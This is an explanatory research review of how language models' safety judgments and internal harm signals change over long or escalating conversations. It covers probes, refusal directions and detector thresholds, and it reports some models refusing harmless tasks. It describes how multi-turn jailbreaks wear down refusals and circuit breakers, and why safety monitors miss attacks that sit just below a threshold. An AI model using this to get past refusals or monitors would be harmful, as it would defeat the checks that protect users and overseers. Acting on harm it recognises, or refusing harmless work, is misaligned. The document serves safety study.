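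Geng and colleagues measured *stated beliefs* by asking the model to choose between two opposing statements. They measured *behaviour* by asking the model what it would do in a concrete situation and having another model judge which side the response supported. The table shows how often the model's position changed.

| Model | Stated belief, after debate | Behaviour, after debate | Stated belief, after persuasion with facts | Behaviour, after persuasion with facts |
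|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 24.4% | 19.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 37.8% | 25.0% |

In a closer look at GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, stated beliefs changed mostly in the early rounds, while behaviour kept shifting further as the conversation continued. A test that only measures stated beliefs after a short discussion could therefore miss some of the change in behaviour.

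Because the two models in each discussion started on opposite sides, a change could go toward refusal as well as away from it. These figures therefore don't measure how much more permissive the models became. Geng and colleagues think Claude's refusals often helped persuade the other model that a request was harmful. Some changes may have been reasonable, since the other model supplied arguments and sometimes facts that might also change a person's mind about a hard dilemma.

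The results of the reading tasks look more like drift. Six models read up to 80,000 words of political writing and answered questions about topics such as gun control. Grok 4 changed 27.2 percent of its stated positions, GPT-5 changed 13.5 percent, and GPT-OSS-120B changed 6.7 percent. Stated positions tended to move toward the politics of the text. They changed less often when the models researched the same works on the web, which usually left only short excerpts and summaries in the context.

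Geng and colleagues tested whether facts about each topic caused these changes by masking the sentences most closely related to it. On a smaller set of conservative texts and topics, Grok 4 changed its position 90 percent of the time, both with the full text and with the 200 most relevant sentences hidden. The overall tenor of the text seems to have mattered more than its specific claims about the topic. This would be assimilation, although the method chose sentences by similarity of meaning and could have missed an argument that applied to the topic indirectly.

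### Conversations that keep pressing

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) studied what happens when a user keeps pursuing a harmful goal. They tested three open models with two goals, one involving specialised medical advice and the other weapons. A second copy of the same model played the user, and Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled every reply as safe or unsafe.

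Depth counts the messages after the opening request, so depth 1 is the model's first reply, depth 11 its sixth and depth 101 its fifty-first. Up to depth 11, Salmani and Lewis generated two alternatives for every message and followed every branch, repeating the process with ten random seeds. For the longer test, they sampled 2,500 conversations for each combination of model and goal. The table shows the share of replies that the classifier labelled safe.

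| Model and goal | Depth 1 | Depth 11 | Depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The decline began at around depth 3 or 4 and slowed later. Averaged across the six rows, the share of safe replies fell from 96 to 49 percent over the first five follow-ups, and then to about 30 percent over the next 45. If conversations never recovered, the early decline would require about one in eight safe ones to turn unsafe at each reply, and at that rate almost none would still be safe at depth 101. Some conversations must therefore either recover or resist much better than others.

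The harmful goal was present from the start of these conversations, so they did not escalate, but a running baseline would still produce a decline. If a request of severity 8 repeats in the toy model, its perceived harm falls from 7 to 3.5 to 1.75 as the baseline rises, so a fully relative judge refuses twice and then accepts. A model might also give in because it copies its own earlier concessions, or because it gives more weight to a user who insists.

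Salmani and Lewis warn that their results don't show that accumulated context alone causes the decline, because the number of turns, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies all change together. They found that the classifier generally rated the user's messages as safer over time while the model's replies became less safe, so increasingly explicit requests can't fully explain the result. However, a message that looks harmless may still pursue the harmful goal indirectly. The classifier's labels are also uncertain, because a hostile conversation may influence them too.

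Context length alone can also change how often models refuse. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave models harmful tasks to carry out with software tools and added up to 200,000 tokens of random text, which contains no persuasion. GPT-4.1 Nano's refusal rate rose from about 5 to 40 percent. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80 percent, although the paper gives its final rate as about 10 percent in one place and half the original rate in another. GPT-5's rate stayed high. Grok 4 Fast also stopped completing harmless tasks at this length, so a change in refusals may reflect general confusion more than a change in the standard of harm.

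### Losing track of a relevant fact

A model can also give unsafe answers late in a conversation because the history affects it too *little*. *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) tested eight models on 500 medical conversations, each with three fixed user messages. In the first, the user described a serious illness, said they planned to treat it without a doctor and asked about medication. The next two pursued the same plan in other ways, for example as an educational or hypothetical question. Every model received the same messages, so the user could not adapt to a model's weaknesses.

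The share of unsafe replies rose from 26.4 percent at the first turn to 63.0 percent at the second, then fell to 53.1 percent at the third. Of the conversations that began with a safe reply, 61.4 percent later included an unsafe one. About a fifth of the conversations with an unsafe second reply had a safe third one. GPT-4o labelled the replies, and in a sample, 94.3 percent of its labels matched those that two physicians had agreed on.

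As with the padlock, an earlier message determines what a later question is about. An anchored judge would read a question about the usual dose in light of the announced plan. A model that judged each message in isolation would be unaffected by a running baseline but would still fail this test. A fall in safe replies doesn't by itself show drift, because the model may have kept its standard and lost track of the facts.

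### Judging a request and responding to it

These results may conflict partly because judging a request is different from responding to it. The judges in the study by Alloula and colleagues only had to label a quoted request. The models in the long conversations had to reply to a user who wanted something, with their own earlier replies in context. They may also have treated the conversation as role-play.

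*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) directly compared models' judgments about whether to proceed with a task and their behavior when doing it, using models that operate a computer on someone's behalf. In one example, a colleague asks the model to book a spa session for a woman who, according to one page, is pregnant and should avoid water above 38°C. According to another page, the tub is at 40°C. When shown the relevant pages and asked whether to proceed, models that reasoned first said to stop on 90 to 97 percent of harmful tasks. When the same models did the tasks themselves, they completed 18 to 51 percent of the harmful actions. They had said to stop on 81 to 89 percent of those completed actions when asked about them.

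These models could recognise the harm and still act, so an unsafe action is poor evidence that a model's harm judgment has changed. Facts from earlier pages also seemed to lose influence. Zhou and colleagues interrupted one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, just before its final click and asked whether the action should go ahead. The answer was no on 29 to 45 percent of harmful tasks when the fact about the person was on the booking site, but on only 2 to 14 percent when the model had read the fact earlier in an email. The harm in these tasks came from combining ordinary facts, so the results may not apply when a user openly asks for something harmful.

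The way a case is told can also change the verdict when a model is only judging it. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Sachdeva (2026) collected 129,156 judgments of everyday dilemmas from four models. For 37.9 percent of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after superficial changes to the text but flipped when the story's point of view changed. Stable verdicts on quoted requests may therefore poorly predict how the same model judges a request made in the conversation itself.

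The distinction doesn't explain everything. Geng and colleagues asked models for their opinions as well as their actions, and the opinions moved too.

### Clear and borderline cases

Geng and colleagues chose safety questions on which models disagreed and dilemmas with no obviously correct answer. Such cases lie near a model's threshold, where a small influence can reverse its verdict, as happened with the borderline items in Sid-Ali's experiment.

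The type of harm also affects how closely a model's behaviour follows its judgment. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) reports that open models identified a request as harmful but gave substantial help anyway in 4 percent of trafficking cases and 79 percent of surveillance cases. This may be because models treat trafficking as plainly forbidden, while surveillance has legitimate uses that make it easier to help with a request they judge harmful.

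Clear harm may slow the decline in long conversations, but it doesn't prevent it. All three models in the study by Salmani and Lewis gave a higher share of safe replies about weapons, the clearer harm, than about medical advice, at both depth 11 and depth 101. But between 56 and 64 percent of the weapons replies at depth 101 were unsafe. The study compared only two goals, so it can't show whether the clarity of the harm caused the difference.

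### Differences between models

Models also differ greatly on the same test. In the medical conversations that began safely, Grok 4.3 later gave unsafe guidance in 24.4 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 96.2 percent. But a model that is steady on one test may not be steady on another. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its stated beliefs less than half as often as GPT-5 after a debate, yet the two changed their behaviour about equally often. GPT-5 kept refusing when Hadeliya and colleagues added random text, even though discussion easily changed its stated beliefs.

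A model can also have a low rate of harmful action because it does less overall. In the computer tasks, models from Anthropic and OpenAI completed at most 3.6 percent of the harmful actions, far fewer than the other general-purpose models. But three of the five versions tested completed only 24 to 66 percent of the matching harmless tasks, compared with more than 90 percent for the other models.

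A model's first reply is a useful but incomplete guide to whether it will stay safe later in the conversation. Jamil and Schmitt ranked their eight models by how often the first reply was unsafe, and again by how often a conversation that began safely later turned unsafe. The two rankings were similar, with a correlation of 0.81, but 4 of the 28 pairs of models were in a different order.

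## Is the internal signal of harm separate from the decision to refuse?

In the long conversations above, models gave more unsafe replies as the turns went by, but their judgment of the harm may not have changed. A probe of their activations could help to check this. If the probe's harm score stays high while refusals become rarer, the models' judgment may have stayed the same.

A probe can track how a model judges harm only if the probe's score reflects harm rather than refusal. Chat models refuse most openly harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a probe trained to tell the two apart may detect upcoming refusal instead of harm. Its score would then fall in any conversation where the model refuses less. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the model judged the requests less harmful, when it had only become less inclined to refuse them.

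### A direction that controls refusal

The concern goes back to Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In each of 13 open chat models, they subtracted the mean activation on harmless instructions from the mean on harmful ones, at every layer and for each token that the chat template adds after the user's message. From the resulting candidate directions, they kept the one that best controlled refusal. Erasing this direction from the activations largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

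In one example, a model with the refusal direction added declined to list three benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. The direction may have made yoga seem harmful to the model. Or it may have made the model refuse, and the model then gave the kind of reason that refusals usually contain. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the name "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, and that the direction might represent harm or danger.

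Later work suggests that refusal doesn't always involve harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of tasks that a model can't do or that the user hasn't specified clearly. Each kind had its own direction, but steering with any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests more often and refusing harmless ones more often. An unclear request isn't dangerous, so a direction can produce refusals without representing harm.

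### Two positions in the prompt

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at the last token of the user's message with those at the last token of the whole input, which comes after the template's closing markers and just before the model's reply. At both tokens, the model has read the entire request.

Researchers averaged a model's activations separately for harmful requests it refused and harmless requests it answered. They then checked which average the model's mistakes were closer to. At the end of the message, harmful requests that the model had answered were closer to the harmful average, and harmless requests that it had refused were closer to the harmless average. Just before the reply, each kind of mistake was closer to the average for requests that the model had handled the same way, whether by answering or refusing.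 The activations therefore seemed to reflect harmfulness at the end of the message and the model's decision just before the reply.

Zhao and colleagues then tested the two directions by *steering*, or adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs. Models refused harmless requests when steered with either the harm direction, taken from the end of the message, or the refusal direction, taken from just before the reply. This result doesn't show whether the two directions are distinct, because a model that represents a request as harmful would also refuse it.

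The *reply-inversion test* avoids this problem by having the model answer "Certainly" if a request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't, so an agreeable answer now indicates harm. For a request to make a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a harmful request, the paper's slides show that adding the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No". If that direction represented harm, adding it should have made "Certainly" more likely.

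A reader of the authors' post about the work objected that answering "No" isn't a refusal, because it answers the question. One author replied that the direction seems to trigger words that usually express refusal, with the choice of words depending on context. This supports distinguishing the direction from harm, but it also suggests that "the decision to refuse" overstates what the direction represents.

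Zhao and colleagues also built a detector called *Latent Guard*. It compares a request's activations with the harmful and harmless averages at every layer and flags the request if they are closer overall to the harmful averages. On persuasively worded requests to one model, Latent Guard was right 75 percent of the time, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier from Meta. The harm signal also changed little after further training taught models to accept harmful instructions.

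### How well the separation holds up

Part of this evidence is weaker than it looks. To collect accepted harmful requests for the test at the end of the message, Zhao and colleagues ran the models without the template's closing markers, which reduces refusals. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar repeated this with 18 models in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (2026) and found that the models mostly became incoherent rather than compliant. For Llama 3 8B, the number of harmful requests counted as accepted rose from 39 to 226, but the share that the model had actually complied with fell from 88 to 10 percent. If the model hadn't accepted most of these requests, their resemblance to refused ones is less surprising.

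The steering result also varies between models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that steering along a harm direction flipped 33 percent of replies in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering initially flipped 23 percent of replies, but it flipped none in a stricter test that matched steering strength and compared the harm direction with random ones.

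Llorente-Saguer also tested models that had never had safety training and models with the refusal direction removed. Harm was about as easy to detect without refusal as with it. The AUROC differed by no more than 0.003 between the ordinary chat models and the versions with refusal removed. So a harm signal can exist without a working refusal mechanism.

The separation may be less complete for moral judgments. Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from two models and tested their moral judgments. OLMo-3's accuracy fell only from 75 to 73 percent, but Llama's fell from 75 to 60 percent. Removing random directions had almost no effect. Refusal and moral judgment therefore seem to overlap more in Llama than in OLMo-3.

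Even within one model, how separate the harm and refusal directions appear depends on the layer and the position in the input where they are measured. A common measure is *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for two directions that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the two directions in Llama 3.1 8B were most similar around layer 12 and nearly at right angles by layer 27. In GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson obtained a similarity of 0.16 when the refusal direction came from later in the input, but 0.98 when both directions came from the end of the message. The 0.98 mostly reflects how the directions were made, because the comparisons that produced them used overlapping sets of requests.

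### Judgment and plan

Mishra and colleagues describe a harm score as a mixture of two signals. If s(x) is the score for a request x, then

s(x) = a·J(x) + b·P(x) + ε

J is the *judgment*, which combines features of the request that bear on harm, such as its topic and the act it asks for. P is the *plan*, which rises with the probability that the model will refuse. The weights of J and P are a and b, and ε is everything else that affects the score. A score is *faithful*, in their terms, to the extent that the judgment dominates it.

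Suppose a harm score equals a times the model's judgment of harm plus b times the strength of its plan to refuse. If a and b are both 1, and the judgment stays at 6 throughout a conversation while the plan falls from 4 to 1, the score falls from 10 to 7 even though the model considers the requests just as harmful as before. Researchers can't work out a and b from the score alone, because the judgment and the plan depend on many of the same features of the request. The score's high accuracy at detecting harm doesn't help either, because refusal also predicts harm well on ordinary requests.

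Mishra and colleagues get around this by comparing models that disagree. They take two models, A and B, and keep only the requests that one refuses and the other answers. On these requests, π_AB is the AUROC of A's score for predicting A's own refusals, and π_BA is the same for B. The *disagreement statistic* is

Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

Suppose A refuses requests 1 and 2 and answers 3 and 4, B does the opposite, and both models have harm scores of 9, 4, 6 and 1 for the four requests. A's refused requests score 9 and 4, and its answered ones score 6 and 1. The refused request scores higher than the answered one in three of the four pairs, so π_AB is 0.75. For B, the refused request scores higher in only one pair, so π_BA is 0.25. The statistic is 0.75 + 0.25 − 1 = 0.

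Π is zero for any score that ignores the model's own behaviour, because such a score is the same for both models and every pair that counts as a success for A counts as a failure for B. If each model's score matched its own decisions perfectly, both AUROCs and Π would be 1. In practice, even the probability that a reply will begin with a typical refusal opening, which is a direct measure of the model's plan, reached only 0.45 to 0.49. The refusal labels came from whole replies and contained errors.

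A value near zero doesn't prove that a score is faithful. Models might share part of their plans, for instance because they all tend to refuse requests that contain certain words, and a score that tracked only this shared part would also give a value near zero.

### What each position carries

Mishra and colleagues tested 15 open chat models with up to 32 billion parameters. They used 19 ways of turning activations into a harm score, including Latent Guard, trained probes and refusal directions, and applied each at both positions that Zhao and colleagues had studied. This gave 38 *readers*.

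On 1,048 requests, Latent Guard's disagreement statistic was 0.04 at the end of the message and 0.23 just before the reply. So the same method, fitted to the same examples, was largely independent of the model's decision at the first position but followed it a few tokens later.

Among harmful requests alone, Latent Guard's score predicted refusal with an AUROC of 0.71 at the end of the message and 0.90 just before the reply. The 0.71 does not by itself show that a plan to refuse is already present by the end of the message, because any model is more likely to refuse requests that look more harmful, and a classifier that saw only the text of the requests reached 0.62. When the comparison was limited to requests that equal shares of the other models had refused, the AUROCs for Latent Guard's score fell to 0.59 and 0.76, respectively.

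A harmless request from another part of the study illustrates the difference. The user asked for four synonyms for "happy" to "murder" in the opening of an essay. Llama 3 8B answered, and Latent Guard flagged the request only at the end of the message, apparently because of the violent word. Gemma 3 12B refused, and Latent Guard flagged the request only at the point just before the reply.

The layer matters as well as the token. Just before the reply, Latent Guard's score was almost independent of the decision to refuse in the first 30 percent of layers, and the link grew stronger from about halfway through the model. This fits Chua and colleagues' finding that the harm and refusal directions separate in late layers. At layer 12 the decision may not have formed yet, so a "refusal" direction taken there could mostly reflect harm.

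### Detecting harm in reworded requests

A signal independent of refusal is useful only if it still detects harm when the wording changes. Mishra and colleagues tested this on 2,248 reworded requests. The harmful ones used slang, misspellings, persuasive arguments or disguises. The harmless ones used similar disguises or contained one or two alarming words.

Any detector can catch more harm by flagging more requests overall, so Mishra and colleagues set each threshold to flag as many harmless requests as the model had refused. The median model refused 4.5 percent of harmless requests. The table shows medians across the 15 models. Its trained classifiers and linear probe all learned from 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless examples, while Latent Guard used its original 100 of each.

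| Method | Harmful requests caught | Disagreement statistic |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32.1% | – |
| Latent Guard, end of message | 22.5% | 0.05 |
| Linear probe, end of message | 31.5% | 0.09 |
| Text classifier, word counts | 23.9% | 0 |
| Text classifier, sentence meaning | 32.7% | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 39.5% | 0 |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 43.9% | 0.42 |
| Probability of a refusal opening | 31.4% | 0.49 |

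At the end of the message, Latent Guard ranked the requests less accurately than the word counter in every model. The linear probe did better, but it only roughly matched a text classifier that represents each request as a list of numbers summarising its meaning. The internal signal at this position may therefore contain little information that isn't already in the wording.

Persuasively worded requests were an exception. On these, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than the comparable text classifier's, and the probe outperformed the classifier in all 15 models. This advantage appeared only with the larger training set.

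Just before the reply, Latent Guard caught 44 percent of harmful requests, compared with 32 percent for refusal. The median improvement within a single model was smaller, at 7.4 percentage points. Directions built to detect refusal caught 40 to 45 percent, about as many as Latent Guard, which suggests that Latent Guard was detecting refusal too.

Much of the improvement also came from how Mishra and colleagues counted refusals. They searched replies for standard phrases, so they missed refusals worded differently. They had counted 135 sampled replies to harmful requests as answers, but only 13 gave harmful help, and most of the others were partial, sanitised or unconventional refusals. A score that follows the plan can detect such near-refusals without a separate judgment of harm.

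More training on harm made probes at this position worse at detecting it. With 100 examples of each kind, a linear probe caught 8.2 points more than refusal did. With 2,000, it caught 2.5 points less, and its disagreement statistic fell from 0.25 to 0.12. The extra training seems to have moved the probe away from the decision, which had been the source of its advantage.

The pattern held across all 38 readers. Those with a statistic of 0.25 or more beat refusal by 4 to 10 points, while those at 0.18 or below gained at most 3 points. Llama Guard 3 beat refusal without following any of the models' decisions, so a detector that is independent of the decision can still detect harm well.

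These results seem to contradict Latent Guard's large lead over Llama Guard 3 on persuasive requests, but the choice of threshold may explain much of the gap. Mishra and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 still ranked persuasively worded requests well, but flagged only 11 percent of those whose plain versions it had caught, because its scores for the rest had fallen below its usual threshold.

The choice of threshold can make an internal signal of harm look more robust than it is. When Mishra and colleagues set the threshold using ordinary harmless requests, a probe flagged 72 percent of the persuasive harmful requests that the models had answered. The same probe flagged about 35 percent of the harmless reworded requests, so it was responding partly to the unusual wording. The 72 percent is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that a judgment of harm survives when refusal fails. A high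 harm score late in a conversation is similarly hard to interpret without scores from harmless conversations in the same style.

### Wording as a common cause

Harm scores and refusals may also move together because both respond to wording. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that models and safety monitors both treat explicit language as a sign of harm. Steering a safety classifier along a direction for explicitness changed its verdict. This experiment used only one classifier, but it shows that a harm score can fall because the wording seems less explicit, even if neither the judgment of harm nor the plan to refuse has weakened.

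In the conversations that Salmani and Lewis studied, a classifier generally rated the user's messages as safer over time. If later messages leave the harmful goal implicit, a score taken at the end of each message could easily fall just because the text contains fewer explicit words.

For some disguised requests, Chua and colleagues found that the harm signal was weak before the model's reply but strong in its first 32 tokens. By then the model is processing its own harmful text, so the stronger signal may reflect the reply's content rather than delayed recognition of the request.

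### One harm direction or several

A single score may also miss part of a model's judgment if different harms have different directions. Zhao and colleagues found that harm directions varied more between categories of risk than refusal directions did. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) examined this variation more closely in *Death by a Thousand Directions* by training probes for 55 kinds of harm, such as employment scams, weapons and racial hatred.

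The 55 directions overlapped heavily. Shah and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B, a single direction accounted for at least 95 percent of the variation in the set, measured by squared length, in every layer except the second-to-last. But they trained each probe on only ten harmful requests from its category, with ten general instructions as the harmless comparison. The probes may have shared a direction partly because they all learned what distinguishes general instructions.

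Some information about harm may lie outside a shared direction. When Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction and trained a new probe on what remained, average accuracy fell only from 90 percent to about 87 percent. Llorente-Saguer ran a similar test and found much less information left after removing the original harm direction. A new direction had an average AUROC of only 0.60 across four chat models. The two studies used different parts of the model and combined tokens differently, which may explain the different results.

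If several directions matter, a harm score could change because the conversation has moved to a different type of harm. A conversation that moves from scams to weapons might score lower by the end along a direction fitted mainly to fraud, even if the model represents weapons as more harmful.

### What a falling score can mean

What a fall in a harm signal during a conversation means depends first on where researchers measured the signal. If they measured it just before the reply, especially in later layers, the fall may show only that the model had become less likely to refuse. The model's judgment of harm may also have weakened, because a decision to refuse can depend on recognising harm. Reblitz-Richardson found evidence of this dependence in OLMo-3, where copying activations along a harm direction from one request to another changed the model's tendency to refuse.

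A fall in the harm signal at the end of the user's message is better evidence about the model's judgment of harm than a fall just before the reply, if the message is the same in each comparison. If the message changes, a text classifier that sees only the latest message can show how much of the fall the change in wording might explain. The training method also matters, because some probes that Mishra and colleagues trained at the position just before the reply were about as independent of the decision to refuse as those trained at the end of the message.

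The disagreement statistic can test this independence directly, but Mishra and colleagues calculated it for individual requests. In a long conversation, the last token of a message could also carry traces of the model's earlier refusals or acceptances. Researchers who measure harm across turns would need to repeat the test with the earlier turns included before treating even that position as a measure of the model's judgment.

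## Does the internal signal of harm fade as a conversation escalates?

Two studies have tracked a harm signal through escalating conversations. One found that a harmful response looks less harmful in a model's activations when more of the conversation comes before it. The other found that harmful and harmless conversations become easier to tell apart at later turns. Both results could be true of the same model, even though they seem to conflict, because the studies made different comparisons and scored them differently.

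### One response with more and more history

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) studied jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse. The conversations they studied begin with harmless questions and work toward a harmful goal, partly by referring back to the model's own replies. They used Llama 3 8B and a version hardened with *circuit breakers*, extra training that interrupts harmful output by changing the activations behind it. In automated tests, the conversations succeeded 64 percent of the time against the ordinary model and 54 percent against the hardened one. In earlier work, circuit breakers had cut the success rate of single-message attacks to an average of 3.8 percent, so they seem to respond to something that escalating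 conversations often lack.

To look for it, Bullwinkel and colleagues took five conversations in which the hardened model eventually gave a harmful response. They kept that final response fixed and varied k, the number of turns the model processed with it. At k = 1, the model processed only the last request and the response. At k = 2, it also processed the previous exchange, and so on back to the start. A token's activations depend on everything before it, so the same words produced different activations at each k.

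For each of the two models, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a small neural network as a probe, using responses from 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless exchanges, each with a single request. The probes labelled 99.7 and 99.9 percent of test tokens correctly. The researchers then measured what share of the tokens in each fixed response the probe labelled harmful.

In both models, that share tended to fall as they added turns. The sharpest drop usually came between k = 1 and k = 2, except in one of the five conversations. With the full conversation included, the response's activations were closer to those of the harmless training examples than the harmful ones.

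Three variations help to show which part of the history matters:

- When a single open request for the harmful content replaced the history, the share of tokens called harmful rose considerably, although the response was the same.
- When one long user message contained the whole conversation up to the response, the results were nearly identical to those for the original conversation. It seems to make little difference whether the model processes the earlier replies as its own.
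- When the response could not draw on the model's earlier replies, the harmful share rose in some conversations and barely changed in others. In the latter, the user's messages may have had most of the effect.

A running baseline, assimilation, or a probe that misreads anything longer than a single exchange would each produce a sharp first drop followed by smaller ones. In the toy model of a running baseline, a request of severity 8 has a perceived harm of 7 on its own, 4 after one turn of severity 7, 2.75 after turns of severity 6 and 7, and 2.25 after turns of severity 5, 6 and 7. The toy model of assimilation gives 8, 5, 3.5 and 2.75 for the same conversations. With a faulty probe, the sharp drop would come from k = 1 to k = 2 because that is where the input stops resembling the probe's training data.

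### What the probe may have been reading

The probe's 99.7 percent accuracy is weaker evidence than it sounds. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe dividing the data into training and test sets at random by token, so tokens from one response could appear in both. All the harmful examples also came from one collection and all the harmless ones from another, so any consistent difference between the collections, such as the full stops Llorente-Saguer noticed, could have helped the probe.

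In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last token of single requests. The probes were over 98 percent accurate on new requests from the same collections, but their accuracy fell by 56 to 99 percentage points on two unseen collections of harmful requests. They were much better at recognising unseen harmless requests, so most of their mistakes were labelling unfamiliar harmful text as harmless. When Wang, Wei and colleagues replaced the harmful content of requests with harmless content but kept the sentence structure, the probes still labelled most of them harmful. Rewording the harmless versions largely fixed this, which suggests that the probes had learned phrasing.

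If Bullwinkel and colleagues' probes behave similarly, adding turns might lower the harmful share just by making the input unfamiliar. The variation with a single long message has only one user turn, which shows that the markers between turns aren't responsible. But that message still contains an entire conversation, which makes it very different from the short requests in the training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know how far the probe captures the model's notion of harm rather than some other difference.

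Still, the shift probably matters in practice. The probe and the circuit breakers were trained on examples from the same collections, so they may respond to similar features of the activations. In these five conversations, the probe mostly classified the response as harmless, and the circuit breakers failed to interrupt it. The hardened model may have been relying on whatever the probe measures.

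The sample is also small and selective. All five conversations had succeeded, all came from one method of escalation, and both models belong to one family. Most importantly, the sample included no harmless conversations of the same length for comparison, so we can't tell whether the history made harmful responses look harmless or lowered the probe's score for every kind of response.

### Harmful and harmless conversations, turn by turn

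Husieva and Alvarez looked at the user's messages instead of the model's responses. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B with three automated methods of leading a model toward a harmful goal. One escalates gradually, one approaches the goal indirectly through fictional characters, and one plans a strategy in advance. Conversations had up to ten turns. They also generated ordinary dialogues from harmless goals for comparison.

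Besides the single-message direction and the control direction with filler turns, Husieva and Alvarez computed a harm direction from the final turns of whole conversations. They measured how well each direction separated harmful from harmless conversations at the last token of the user's message. AUROC rose from the early turns to the late ones, especially for the final-turn direction. The rise was clearest in conversations that escalated gradually or used fictional characters, and separation was best in the middle and late layers.

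They also varied what the model processed before that last token:

| Condition | What the model processes |
|---|---|
| Full | The whole conversation up to the current message |
| No history | The current message alone |
| Neutral history | The original goal, stated openly after harmless filler turns |
| Compressed | The whole conversation in a single user message |

The full conversation gave the best separation. Removing the history or compressing the conversation into one message generally lowered AUROC. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that using a single message made almost no difference, but they were reading the response and counting harmful tokens.

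The harm directions had only a weak cosine similarity to a proxy for the refusal direction, which compares the final turns of successful attacks with those of failed ones. The labels describe the outcome of the whole conversation, so a reply that was too vague to be useful might count as a failure without being a refusal. Husieva and Alvarez also measured the proxy at a later token than the harm directions. The weak similarity adds only a little to the evidence that harm and refusal are separate.

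They conclude that these conversations do not succeed by suppressing the model's representation of harm. That is possible, since a model can represent harm and still comply. *SafeDepth* (2026) reports that 62 of 200 harmful prompts produced a positive danger score inside a model and still ended in a harmful answer. But a rising AUROC isn't enough to establish the conclusion. An escalating conversation starts with harmless requests, so at first nothing could separate it well from a harmless conversation. Separation should improve as the requests become more harmful, even if the model's standard for harm is becoming looser.

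The fully relative judge in the toy model would pass this test. Suppose one conversation climbs from severity 1 to severity 8 while another stays at 1. Perceived harm is 0 in both at the first turn. By the eighth, it is 1.98 in the climbing conversation and still 0 in the flat one. Across many such pairs, the AUROC would rise from 0.5 to 1, yet the judge would never refuse, because it refuses only when perceived harm reaches 3.

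### A shift that AUROC cannot show

AUROC misses a fall when harmful and harmless scores drop by the same amount, as in the earlier example with six messages. It can also miss a fall when they drop by different amounts. Suppose that in the early turns of some conversations, every harmless message has a harm score of −1 and every harmful one has a score of +1. In the later turns, the harmless messages score −4 and the harmful ones −1.

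| | Harmless score | Harmful score | AUROC | Harmful messages caught by a threshold of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early turns | −1 | +1 | 1 | All |
| Late turns | −4 | −1 | 1 | None |

The gap between the groups has widened from 2 to 3, yet the threshold now misses every harmful message.

If the scores vary, the AUROC can rise while the threshold misses more harmful messages. Suppose the scores are spread evenly up to 1.2 points on either side of these values. In the early turns, the groups overlap slightly and the AUROC is about 0.986. In the later turns, they no longer overlap, so the AUROC is 1, but the share of harmful messages above the threshold falls from 92 percent to 8 percent.

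This could reconcile the two studies. Bullwinkel and colleagues counted how many tokens fell on the harmful side of a fixed boundary, which is similar to the last column of the table. Husieva and Alvarez measured ranking separately at each stage. If long histories lower the scores of everything, harmful or not, the first measure will fall while the second holds steady or improves.

Computing a single AUROC across all stages would reveal part of the shift. In the example, a harmful message from a late turn scores −1, the same as a harmless message from an early turn. If the stages contain equal numbers of messages and a tie counts as half, the combined AUROC is 0.875. Average scores for harmful and harmless messages at each stage would show the shift directly.

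Something similar happens with real detectors, at least on single messages. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that use a model's internal signals, with thresholds set to allow false alarms on about 5 percent of harmless messages. On one family of attacks, a detector had an AUROC of 0.942 with Llama 2 but caught 11.4 percent of the attacks. With Llama 3, it had an AUROC of 0.918 but caught 0.2 percent. The attack scores with Llama 2 were bunched just below the threshold, so letting the false alarm rate rise from 5.4 to 7.6 percent would have caught all of the attacks.

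Tehabsim and colleagues call this an *operating-point failure*, meaning that the ranking is good but the threshold is in the wrong place. In a *ranking failure*, the detector scores attacks no higher than harmless messages, so no threshold can fix it. The question about escalating conversations is partly which of these failures occurs.

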